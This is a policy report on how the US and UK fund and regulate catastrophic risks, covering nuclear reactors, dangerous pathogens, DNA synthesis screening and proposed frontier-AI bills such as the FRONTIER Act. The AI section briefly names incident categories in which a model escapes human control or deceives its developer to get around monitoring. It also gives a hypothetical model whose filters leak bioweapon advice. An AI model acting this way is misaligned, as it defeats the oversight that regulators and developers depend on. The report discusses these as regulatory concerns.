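| Government AI safety work | Up to $10 million (2024): the AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | About £66 million a year: the AI Security Institute |

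The American pandemic figure also includes drugs for chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks, but leaves out basic research at the National Institutes of Health and disease tracking by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. One identifiable British item is a 2022 pledge of £160 million to CEPI over five years. The AI figures cover only the two governments' specialist institutes and exclude research grants and military work.

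NASA's spending has probably risen since 2023, as the agency asked for about $250 million for 2024 to build NEO Surveyor. Recent figures are harder to check because the 2027 request does not report what NASA spent in the last completed year, according to The Planetary Society's *Missing funding data*.

By these figures, the United States spends about twenty times as much on medical countermeasures as on asteroids, but the spending does not necessarily reduce risk twenty times as much. The survey of kilometre-scale asteroids cost a few million dollars a year and removed much of the uncertainty about the most dangerous objects, a gain no later survey can repeat. Much of the stockpile's budget replaces expired products, which preserves protection without adding any. Britain's AI institute has several times the budget of its American counterpart, but the American institute may have more influence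 over the leading AI companies because most of them are in the United States.

Some of the most useful decisions barely show up as spending, or show up as more spending on the danger they reduce. The halt to nuclear tests, for example, would appear in a budget table as an increase in the nuclear weapons budget.

### Impoundment

An executive impounds money by delaying or refusing to spend what the legislature has appropriated. US presidents have done this since Thomas Jefferson. Impoundment can also restrain a dangerous programme, as when the Kennedy administration refused in the early 1960s to spend extra money that Congress had added for the B-70, a nuclear bomber.

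President Nixon withheld billions of dollars from programmes he disliked, and Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. A president who wants to cancel spending must now ask Congress and may withhold the money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress decides. The president must then release the money unless Congress has passed a law cancelling the spending (a rescission). The Act also permits temporary delays for reasons such as preparing for contingencies or saving money through efficiency, but not simply because the president opposes the policy. The Government Accountability Office reports violations and can sue.

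Trump and his budget director, Russell Vought, have argued that the Impoundment Control Act is unconstitutional. They followed its procedure in mid-2025, when Congress agreed to cancel $9 billion, mostly foreign aid. In late August they tried a "pocket rescission", in which Trump asked Congress to cancel another $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days the Act gives Congress to decide. The Government Accountability Office considers this illegal. In September the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion while a lawsuit over the money continued. The order was not a final ruling, but the majority thought the administration had made a sufficient case that the Act prevents private groups from bringing such a suit.

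If that view prevails, enforcement will depend largely on the Government Accountability Office, which has sued only once, in 1975. In August 2025 the office found that the National Institutes of Health had broken the Act by withholding research money, but a finding does not release funds. The later dispute over Gavi's money shows that Congress may have to negotiate again for funds it has already appropriated.

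Programmes that take many years are the most vulnerable to funding gaps. A telescope team that loses a year's money may lose engineers it cannot easily rehire. NASA already has to plan for very different budgets. The administration proposed $3.89 billion for its science programmes for 2027 (Payload, *Advocates Ready For NASA Science Funding Fight, Part II*, 2026), while Congress had provided $7.25 billion for 2026 (The Planetary Society, *Save NASA Science 2025*, 2025). Even if Congress approves more than the administration proposed, the programmes benefit only if the executive spends the money.

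Congress can prevent pocket rescissions, in which a president withholds money until it expires, by letting the money remain available until an agency spends it, as it has done for BioShield. A president could still delay the spending. The Impoundment Control Act gives individual projects much less protection than whole appropriations. The health department could cancel its mRNA contracts without impounding anything, provided it spent the money on other countermeasures that the appropriation allowed. To protect a particular vaccine or telescope, Congress has to name it in the law and state the amount.

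## Regulation of nuclear plants and dangerous pathogens

Governments mostly have to regulate power companies, universities and biotechnology firms to change how they behave. Nuclear power is the best-documented case of regulation to prevent rare disasters, although a reactor accident would not be a global catastrophe. The World Health Organization expected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed to radiation from Chernobyl. An escaped pathogen could kill far more people, but American rules on pathogen research are weaker than those on nuclear power and leave out more of those who do the work.

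### From statute to enforced rule

Congress rarely writes technical standards. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives a regulator broad power to set them, and since 1975 that regulator has been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). To make a binding rule, a US agency normally publishes a proposal with its reasons, invites public comments, and then publishes a final version that responds to the main objections.

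Regulating a known hazard can take years. In 1980 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission identified station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant, as an unresolved safety problem. It proposed a rule in 1986 and issued it in 1988. Each owner then had to show how long its reactor could survive a blackout, usually four or eight hours.

Rules also need enforcement. In the United States, nobody may run a commercial reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NRC inspectors work full-time at every operating plant, and owners must report safety problems. The NRC can fine an owner or shut the plant down. Owners and opponents of nuclear plants can challenge a rule in court, where judges may strike it down if the agency exceeded its powers, ignored evidence or skipped a required step. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to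 an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so it is riskier for an agency to interpret an old law broadly to cover a new technology.

An agency may lack the expertise to check what a company tells it. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Money is less of a problem for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which recovers nearly all of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but funding a regulator this way gives it some reason to keep the industry in business.

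The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) failed to act independently of the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in the lid of the reactor vessel and drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the lid, leaving only a steel lining less than a centimetre thick. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the cost to the owner had influenced the delay. Pressure can also come from the White House. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause.

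### Nuclear safety by numerical target

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals for reactors. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death or to their risk of dying of cancer, which is roughly 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million a year, respectively. Engineers cannot easily test a plant against such small health risks, so the NRC also uses a simpler measure, the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents per year in which a reactor's fuel overheats and is badly damaged. The target is at most 1 in 10,000, or 1 in 100,000 for accidents that also release a large amount of radiation before people nearby can leave.

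Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how often an accident will damage a reactor's core. They list events that could start an accident and trace which safety systems would have to fail for each one to damage the core. They use records of pumps, valves and generators to estimate how often each system fails. They then multiply the probabilities along each path from starting event to core damage, and add the results.

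Suppose, for illustration, that a plant loses grid power about once in 33 years (0.03 a year), that each of its two emergency generators fails 3% of the time, and that in 20% of cases the grid does not recover before the core overheats. If the generators fail independently, then:

0.03 × (0.03 × 0.03) × 0.2 = about 5 in a million per year

If a single cause, such as a flood, disables both generators in 1% of grid failures, the total rises twelvefold, to about 65 in a million, and this one path takes up two-thirds of the target. Something similar happened at Fukushima in 2011, when an earthquake cut the grid connection and the tsunami that followed flooded the generators. An assessment that omits such shared causes can therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

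Reactors must meet detailed engineering rules whatever their calculated risk, and the target is not a legal limit. The NRC uses the numbers mainly to decide whether a new requirement is worthwhile or whether an owner may relax an old one. For example, an owner that wants to test a pump less often calculates how the change would affect core damage frequency. Under its guidance, the NRC considers an increase below 1 in a million a year very small, and it normally refuses one above 1 in 100,000.

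A fleet of 100 reactors that exactly met the target would accumulate 3,000 reactor-years in 30 years:

expected core damage accidents = 100 × 30 × 0.0001 = 0.3

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^3,000 = about 26%

If every American reactor only just met the target for core damage frequency, there would be about a one-in-four chance of at least one damaged core in 30 years, and about a 3% chance of a large early release of radioactive material. Most American plants have calculated core damage frequencies below the target. At a frequency of 3 in 100,000 per reactor per year, the chance of at least one damaged core in 30 years would be about 9%.

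The historical record is somewhat worse than the target. Commercial reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had five major core melts, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. The sample is tiny, and American regulators would never have licensed Chernobyl's design. But the three melts at Fukushima had one cause, and a calculation that treats reactors as independent underestimates the chance of several failing together.

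After Fukushima, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators that could survive a similar event. Its staff later proposed that this equipment must also withstand newly calculated flood and earthquake hazards. In 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to drop that requirement from the final rule, which shows that identifying a hazard does not ensure that anyone will pay to protect against it.

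### Whether strict rules made energy dirtier

Critics of the NRC argue that its rules made reactors so expensive that utilities burned coal and gas instead. According to commonly cited estimates, accidents and air pollution cause about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, 3 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power, including those from Chernobyl and Fukushima. Economists have estimated that Germany's reactor closures after 2011 caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly from air pollution.

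Defenders of regulation reply that it was only one reason for the costs. American reactor orders had collapsed by the mid-1970s, before the accident at Three Mile Island, as growth in electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose. MIT researchers who analysed five decades of costs attributed over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising workers, and found that safety rules explained only part of the rising cost of containment buildings. However, some of the supervision was a response to regulation, so this evidence does not show that the NRC was blameless. Accidents also harm clean energy. After Fukushima, Japan shut down all its reactors and burned more fossil fuel for years.

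Both sides are partly right, and the problem seems to be that the NRC doesn't have to compare nuclear power's risks with those of the alternatives. One of its 1986 goals was that nuclear power should be no more dangerous to society than competing ways of generating electricity. But its numerical targets cover only the reactor's own risks, so an analyst can show that a new requirement makes a plant safer without asking whether the expense will keep a coal plant open. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to add to its mission that regulation should not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy, and in 2025 Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Deadlines will save money, but they don't require the NRC to compare nuclear power with the alternatives, and they could make another Davis-Besse more likely.

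### Pathogens on a list

In 1995 an Ohio microbiologist with links to white supremacists bought plague bacteria by mail. Possessing them was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by regulating transfers of listed pathogens, and it extended the rules to possession after the anthrax letters of 2001.

The US Federal Select Agent Program covers about 60 pathogens and toxins, including Ebola virus, anthrax bacteria and the 1918 influenza virus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention run it with the Department of Agriculture. Laboratories must register before holding a listed agent, undergo inspections, and report any theft, loss or release. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. The rules apply to both private companies and universities, and violations can lead to fines or prison.

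Registered laboratories can still make serious mistakes. For about a decade, the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah sent out live anthrax that its staff believed they had killed with radiation. It reached almost 200 laboratories before a private company noticed in 2015. The rules also cover only the pathogens that the government lists. It did not list the virus that causes COVID-19, though in 2021 it listed certain hybrids of that virus and the SARS virus of 2003.

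### Conditions on research funding

The US select agent list controls who may hold a dangerous pathogen but does little to control what experiments they do with it. In 2011, two federally funded teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Scientists call such work gain-of-function research. Its supporters hope it will help them predict how viruses evolve and prepare vaccines, while its opponents fear that an altered virus will escape.

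The government responded mainly with conditions on its grants, which it can impose faster than regulations because the law on rulemaking exempts them from public notice and comment. A 2012 policy required extra review for work with 15 listed agents. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. The pause stopped 21 projects, ten of which later received exemptions. A 2017 policy replaced the pause with a review by the health department. The agency funding a project decided whether to refer it, and only a handful of projects reached the reviewers in five years. A broader policy issued in 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

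The day before, Trump signed an executive order calling for a replacement within 120 days. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, then ended support for "dangerous" gain-of-function work in countries of concern or without adequate oversight and suspended the rest, according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine. The suspension affected 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Critics thought tuberculosis was an odd priority because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

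The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), took more than fourteen months. It replaces lists of pathogens with criteria based on what an experiment might produce. It bans federal funding for work that aims at, achieves or has "a substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the work could also cause serious harm to society. The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

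Researchers must state in writing whether a proposal might qualify. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at their institution helps them weigh the risks and benefits and plan changes that would keep the work within the rules. A single independent, government-wide body then advises the funding agency, within 90 days if possible. The same body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers reported no danger. Violators can lose their grants immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

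The boundary between banned and reviewable work is vague. An experiment with a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome is banned, while one with a "non-trivial likelihood" may go to review, and neither phrase is defined numerically. For example, scientists often adapt a human virus to infect mice so they can test a vaccine. This changes which species the virus infects, so whether it is allowed depends on a judgement about harm to society. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long favoured stricter oversight, told Huxiu (虎嗅网) that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, accused the government of trying to discourage all research on infectious disease. An officer of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer laboratories and training instead of risking a ban on useful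 work.

Published examples of permitted and banned experiments would help more than a numerical threshold, which would not solve this problem because there are no failure records for viruses that do not exist yet. But the policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended projects on hold until NIH's own requirements were ready. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes, was still advising institutions to watch for those requirements.

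NIH is also rewriting its general laboratory safety rules, which now cover only work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. A draft that NIH (2026) published in August would extend them to natural pathogens that infect people and require institutions to report every incident in the two highest-security classes of laboratory. These rules, too, would be a condition of NIH funding.

### Privately funded research

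A company that takes no federal money is not bound by these funding conditions, but it must still obey the select agent rules. The July policy only "strongly" encourages such companies to set up equivalent oversight, and warns that not doing so may affect their chances of getting federal money later. According to a footnote, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require a new statute.

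US rules only partly cover research that universities fund themselves. In 2022 Boston University researchers combined the outer protein of the Omicron variant with the original COVID-19 virus, and the hybrid killed 80% of the infected mice. The university said it had not needed NIH's approval because it had paid for the experiments itself. Under the 2026 policy, the university would have to assess such work and, if it met the policy's definition, report it each year, but the funding ban would still not apply.

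Britain has avoided this gap. Its rules on genetically modified organisms apply to every laboratory, regardless of who funds it, and the Health and Safety Executive must consent before work in the two most dangerous classes begins.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who cannot obtain a listed virus may be able to build it. Companies make DNA to order from a customer's sequence, and skilled scientists can assemble the pieces. Researchers made poliovirus this way in 2002. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first safeguards to private organizations' response to that work.

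A supplier that screens its orders checks who the customer is and what the ordered sequence encodes. Software divides the sequence into short windows and compares each window, and the protein it would produce, with known genomes. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a supplier following the 2024 federal framework flags a window if its best match is a regulated pathogen or toxin, unless an unregulated organism contains the identical sequence. The exception matters because dangerous microbes share many ordinary genes with harmless ones. Staff then examine the flagged order and may question the customer, refuse the sale or report the order.

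This method misses dangerous agents that aren't on the lists of regulated agents, and customers can disguise their orders. In a test published in 2024, an MIT team led by Kevin Esvelt ordered camouflaged fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. Suppliers updated the software, which then caught most but not all of the redesigned toxins.

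US screening of synthetic DNA orders was voluntary until the 2024 framework made it a condition of federal research funding. On 5 November 2026, fifteen months after its own deadline, the White House issued a stricter policy. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life-science money will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, using software tested by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They must also check who their customers are, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory, must refuse unauthorized jobs. Harvard Medical School reports that grant recipients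 of the National Institutes of Health must comply by 13 July 2027 for DNA and 11 October 2027 for the machines.

Independent testing is an improvement, because suppliers previously vouched for themselves. But Esvelt pointed out that a terrorist could order many shorter fragments from different companies (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Gronvall noted that the policy doesn't cover machines already in use or the many ways of altering DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. NIST also may not get the money for its new duties.

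The policy also does not bind private buyers or the suppliers that serve only them. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines. The Commerce Department would have a year to issue binding rules. Both bills lapse in January 2027 if Congress does not pass them. NTI is aiming for a law early in the next Congress, so private orders would probably not face binding rules before 2028.

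Mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis has unusual support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers have a commercial motive, since those that already screen compete with firms that save money by not screening. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026), Hopkins lists industry capture of the regulator among the risks, but expects American rules to spread abroad because foreign suppliers will want to sell to American customers.

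The British government published guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA in October 2024 but left it voluntary. Cost is one obstacle to wider adoption of screening, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which presents a shared software tool meant to spare each company the expense of building its own.

### What other hazards could borrow

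| Rules | Who must comply | What the rules test | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor licensing | Every operator | Engineering standards, supported by accident frequencies | Shutdown |
| Select agent programme | Anyone holding a listed agent | Whether the agent is on the list | Prison |
| July 2026 research policy | Recipients of federal life-science funds | Experts' judgement of likely outcomes | Up to five years without those funds |
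| November 2026 DNA policy | The same recipients, and suppliers that want their business | Similarity to dangerous sequences | Up to five years without those funds |

Universal coverage is probably the most valuable feature of the older programmes. Conditions on government funding work well while the government pays for most of the dangerous work, but they weaken as private money and cheaper equipment spread. They are therefore a poor model for advanced AI, which companies develop largely with their own money.

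Separating the agency that regulates an activity from the one that promotes it is also easy to copy. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped through leaking drains at Pirbright in southern England, a site that a government institute shared with a vaccine company. The agriculture department licensed the site and was also one of the institute's main customers. After an inquiry, ministers transferred responsibility for inspections to the Health and Safety Executive. The US National Institutes of Health has a similar conflict of interest, because it enforces safety conditions on research that it chooses and pays for.

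The numerical target is harder to apply to pathogens or AI. It works for reactors because engineers have decades of records on pumps and generators, and because society can survive an occasional failure. If 100 laboratories each had a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of starting a pandemic, the chance of at least one pandemic in 30 years would again be 26%, which would be intolerable. To keep it below 0.1%, each laboratory would need a risk of about 1 in 3 million a year, and no laboratory could demonstrate that from its own accident record. Regulators could still require licences, outside inspections and reports of near misses without a reliable estimate of the risk. The near-miss reports would also supply some of the data that a numerical target needs.

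## Proposed national rules for the most capable AI models

No US federal law requires a company to test an AI model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, which focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Members of Congress from both parties have proposed national rules, but Congress has not passed any.

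The proposals apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies need to know in advance whether a law covers their model, so two of the bills set a threshold based on the computing power used in training. The threshold is 10^26 arithmetic operations, the same as California's. Computing power is easy to measure but is an imperfect guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less of it.

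The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026.

| Proposal | Covers | Main duties | Who acts | Power over a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Developers using over 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports, outside verification | Commerce Department | Can suspend or restrict it | In two House committees |
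| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Models above the same threshold | Take part in federal testing | Energy Department | Can bar release only if the developer does not cooperate | In a Senate committee |
| Lieu-Moran bill | Powerful frontier models | Build in a "kill switch" | Department of Homeland Security | Can order a shutdown | No floor vote |
| Senate duty-of-care talks | Models with the most advanced abilities | Take reasonable precautions | Probably the Commerce Department | Could block release | No text as of September |
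| Anthropic's draft | Models that could cause mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Outside evaluation | Federal government, through a court | Can block release if a court agrees | Not introduced; under revision |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The outline has no legal text to compare with the other bills. Most of these sponsors will probably have to start again when the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

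### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. This threshold is far below a global catastrophe, which is probably an advantage because regulators would learn from smaller disasters and near misses.

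Every company that trains a frontier model would have to publish a report on it by the time it releases the model. The report would have to include the results of any tests for catastrophic risk. The company would also have to tell the Commerce Department about any "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. These incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring.

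Companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years, and earned more than $50 million in that time, would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department, and send the department regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Each year they would have to hire an outside auditor to check whether they had followed the framework.

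The strictest duties would apply to companies with at least $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue over the same period. These companies would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether a company's framework and safeguards were adequate, while the yearly auditor would check only whether the company had followed its framework. Verifiers would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months.

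The verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the bill doesn't specify how to do this cost-benefit calculation. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a pandemic that kills a million Americans. At $12 million per statistical life, the expected loss is $12 billion, so the model could pass if it were worth $20 billion to its users. A fixed limit on the probability of disaster, like the NRC's target for reactors, would probably rule it out, though nobody can yet estimate such probabilities well.

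The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If more efficient training methods let a small company build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it. The verification duty would also start late, because the department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and the largest companies would have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. Each violation of the reporting or verification rules could cost up to $1 million a day.

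### What would happen after a failed test

Suppose one of the largest AI companies tests a new model before release and finds that it gives a person with no laboratory training usable advice on making a virus spread more easily. The company's filters block only some requests for this advice.

Under the FRONTIER Act, this result alone would not count as a critical safety incident, so the 72-hour deadline would not apply. The company's verifier would be the main safeguard. If the new evidence undermined an earlier favourable assessment, the verifier would have seven days to send a supplemental report to the company and the government. The company would then have seven days to explain how it planned to fix the problem, and the verifier would give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate. The Act would penalize a company for not responding, but it does not clearly require the company to make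 the fixes, although the department's rules could.

If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill defines "imminent" broadly, as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so a court might accept that the risk is present as soon as people can use the model, even if an attack is months away.

The secretary could then issue a provisional order stopping the model's release, internal use or further development. The company would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this step if there was no time. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, so if the company and the secretary both used all their time, the secretary would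 have only five days left to issue a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making new findings.

Violating either kind of order could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could lead to up to ten years in prison. A company could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but before the final order, courts could review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds.

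A smaller developer with the same test result would have no verifier. If it had spent less than $1 billion, it would not have to disclose its assessment until it released the model, so the secretary might not hear of the danger before then.

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would have government experts do the testing. In a letter quoted by Solender, the two senators wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". As introduced in September 2025, their bill would require developers to give the Energy Department whatever it needed, including code and model weights, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. A company would have to cooperate before releasing a model, but the bill would not stop it from releasing one that failed. The department would report what it learned to Congress and propose permanent rules, and the programme would end after seven years.

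The bill by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require a way for people to switch off powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). These provisions address a weakness in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. A shutdown could stop a model running on the company's own servers, but it would do little about a model whose weights the company had already published, because nobody can recall the copies.

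The outcome under the Senate plan is harder to predict, because its negotiators have not settled the government's powers. John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are discussing a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design AI products with the goal of preventing catastrophe. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) says the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the government could block a release and that the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In this example, the company would struggle to show that leaky filters were a reasonable precaution.

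Anthropic's draft law, which Politico published in October, covers models that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage by developing a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping control, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). To block such a model, the government would have to convince a court that the catastrophic risk was imminent. The company could keep offering the model in the meantime.

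Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today, and fears that passing it would prevent stronger rules later. The draft would let evaluators work without a licence and would override some state laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the criticism.

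There is a reasonable case for involving a court early, since an official could use a safety order to punish a company for political reasons, and 45 days offline could seriously harm a business. But judges would have to assess technical and possibly secret evidence while the public remained exposed. The FRONTIER Act's approach seems better suited to a fast-moving danger, though it would be safer with quick court review of provisional orders. The Act also has a restriction that has received less attention than Anthropic's. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

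### Government control or self-regulation

The case for self-regulation is that AI companies understand their models better than anyone else and can change a safety test in days, while a federal rule can take years. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that the companies "can self-police". Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who disagrees with Trump that AI risk is a "hoax", wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, some of which Congress could later write into law.

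In October the White House and several leading companies released a voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the agreement in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

A company that delays a risky model bears all the losses from the delay, while most of the people it protects are not its customers. Companies are therefore most likely to break voluntary promises when a competitor is about to release a better model. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes much tighter government control. Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities, and set the safeguards for each level. Examiners would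 work inside the companies, as they do in bank and nuclear regulation.

None of the bills in Congress goes as far as nuclear reactor licensing, which requires operators to satisfy the regulator before they start. Registration under the FRONTIER Act requires a form and a fee, and the department has no discretion to refuse it. Full licensing would catch a dangerous model before release rather than after. But it would require standards that don't yet exist, and an overworked agency might approve models without checking them properly or delay harmless ones for months.

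The FRONTIER Act is a compromise between these positions. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports it because licensed verifiers can update their methods as models change, which they could not do if Congress wrote detailed technical standards into law. The bill's weakness is that each company would choose its own verifier. Verifiers would have to be independent of the industry and could lose their licences for poor work, but they would compete for very few customers. The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits unless someone proves wilful misconduct. This protection removes one reason to be careful, though few firms might take the job without it.

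The government could assess the companies itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that this might be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier laboratories. It also examines a framework that requires a government test before a model is released but lets the company go ahead if the testers miss a deadline. Under that framework, an understaffed agency could miss deadlines and let untested models be released, so the government's existing AI testing centre would need a much larger budget.

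### A national ceiling or a national floor

Preemption occurs when national law displaces state law on the same matter. Congress can set a ceiling, which stops states from adding requirements, or a floor, which lets them go further.

The June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". The Institute for Law & AI considered the draft the best attempt at a federal framework so far but said Congress should not pass it without narrowing the preemption.

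The sponsors narrowed the preemption of state law in the July text, which displaces state rules on only three subjects, all concerning catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and enforce general laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI then called the July text "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", in a statement published by Capitol Releases. But the preemption became stronger in one respect, because the July text has no expiry date.

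The sponsors want to avoid what the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte calls a patchwork of state regulations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the kind the bill is meant to displace. The sponsors' position has some merit, because a model released in one state is available in all of them, and a state cannot easily test for weapons knowledge that the federal government keeps secret. State attorneys general would also keep a role, since they could receive companies' reports and sue to enforce the federal rules.

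So far, differing state laws look like a modest burden. California gives companies 15 days to report most serious incidents and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company can comply with both by meeting the shorter deadline. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while milder ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. The stronger argument for a federal floor is that a permanent ceiling would end state experiments, and a later administration could neglect the federal rules while states were unable to replace them. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect how California carries out its law to influence AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

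The July text also has two gaps that its sponsors could close while keeping a national standard. Preemption would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large companies would have a year to publish their safety frameworks, so for some months neither the states nor the federal government could enforce the duty to publish. Preemption would also cover anyone who builds an AI model, including companies too small for the federal rules, so a state could not require a safety framework from a developer that Congress had exempted.

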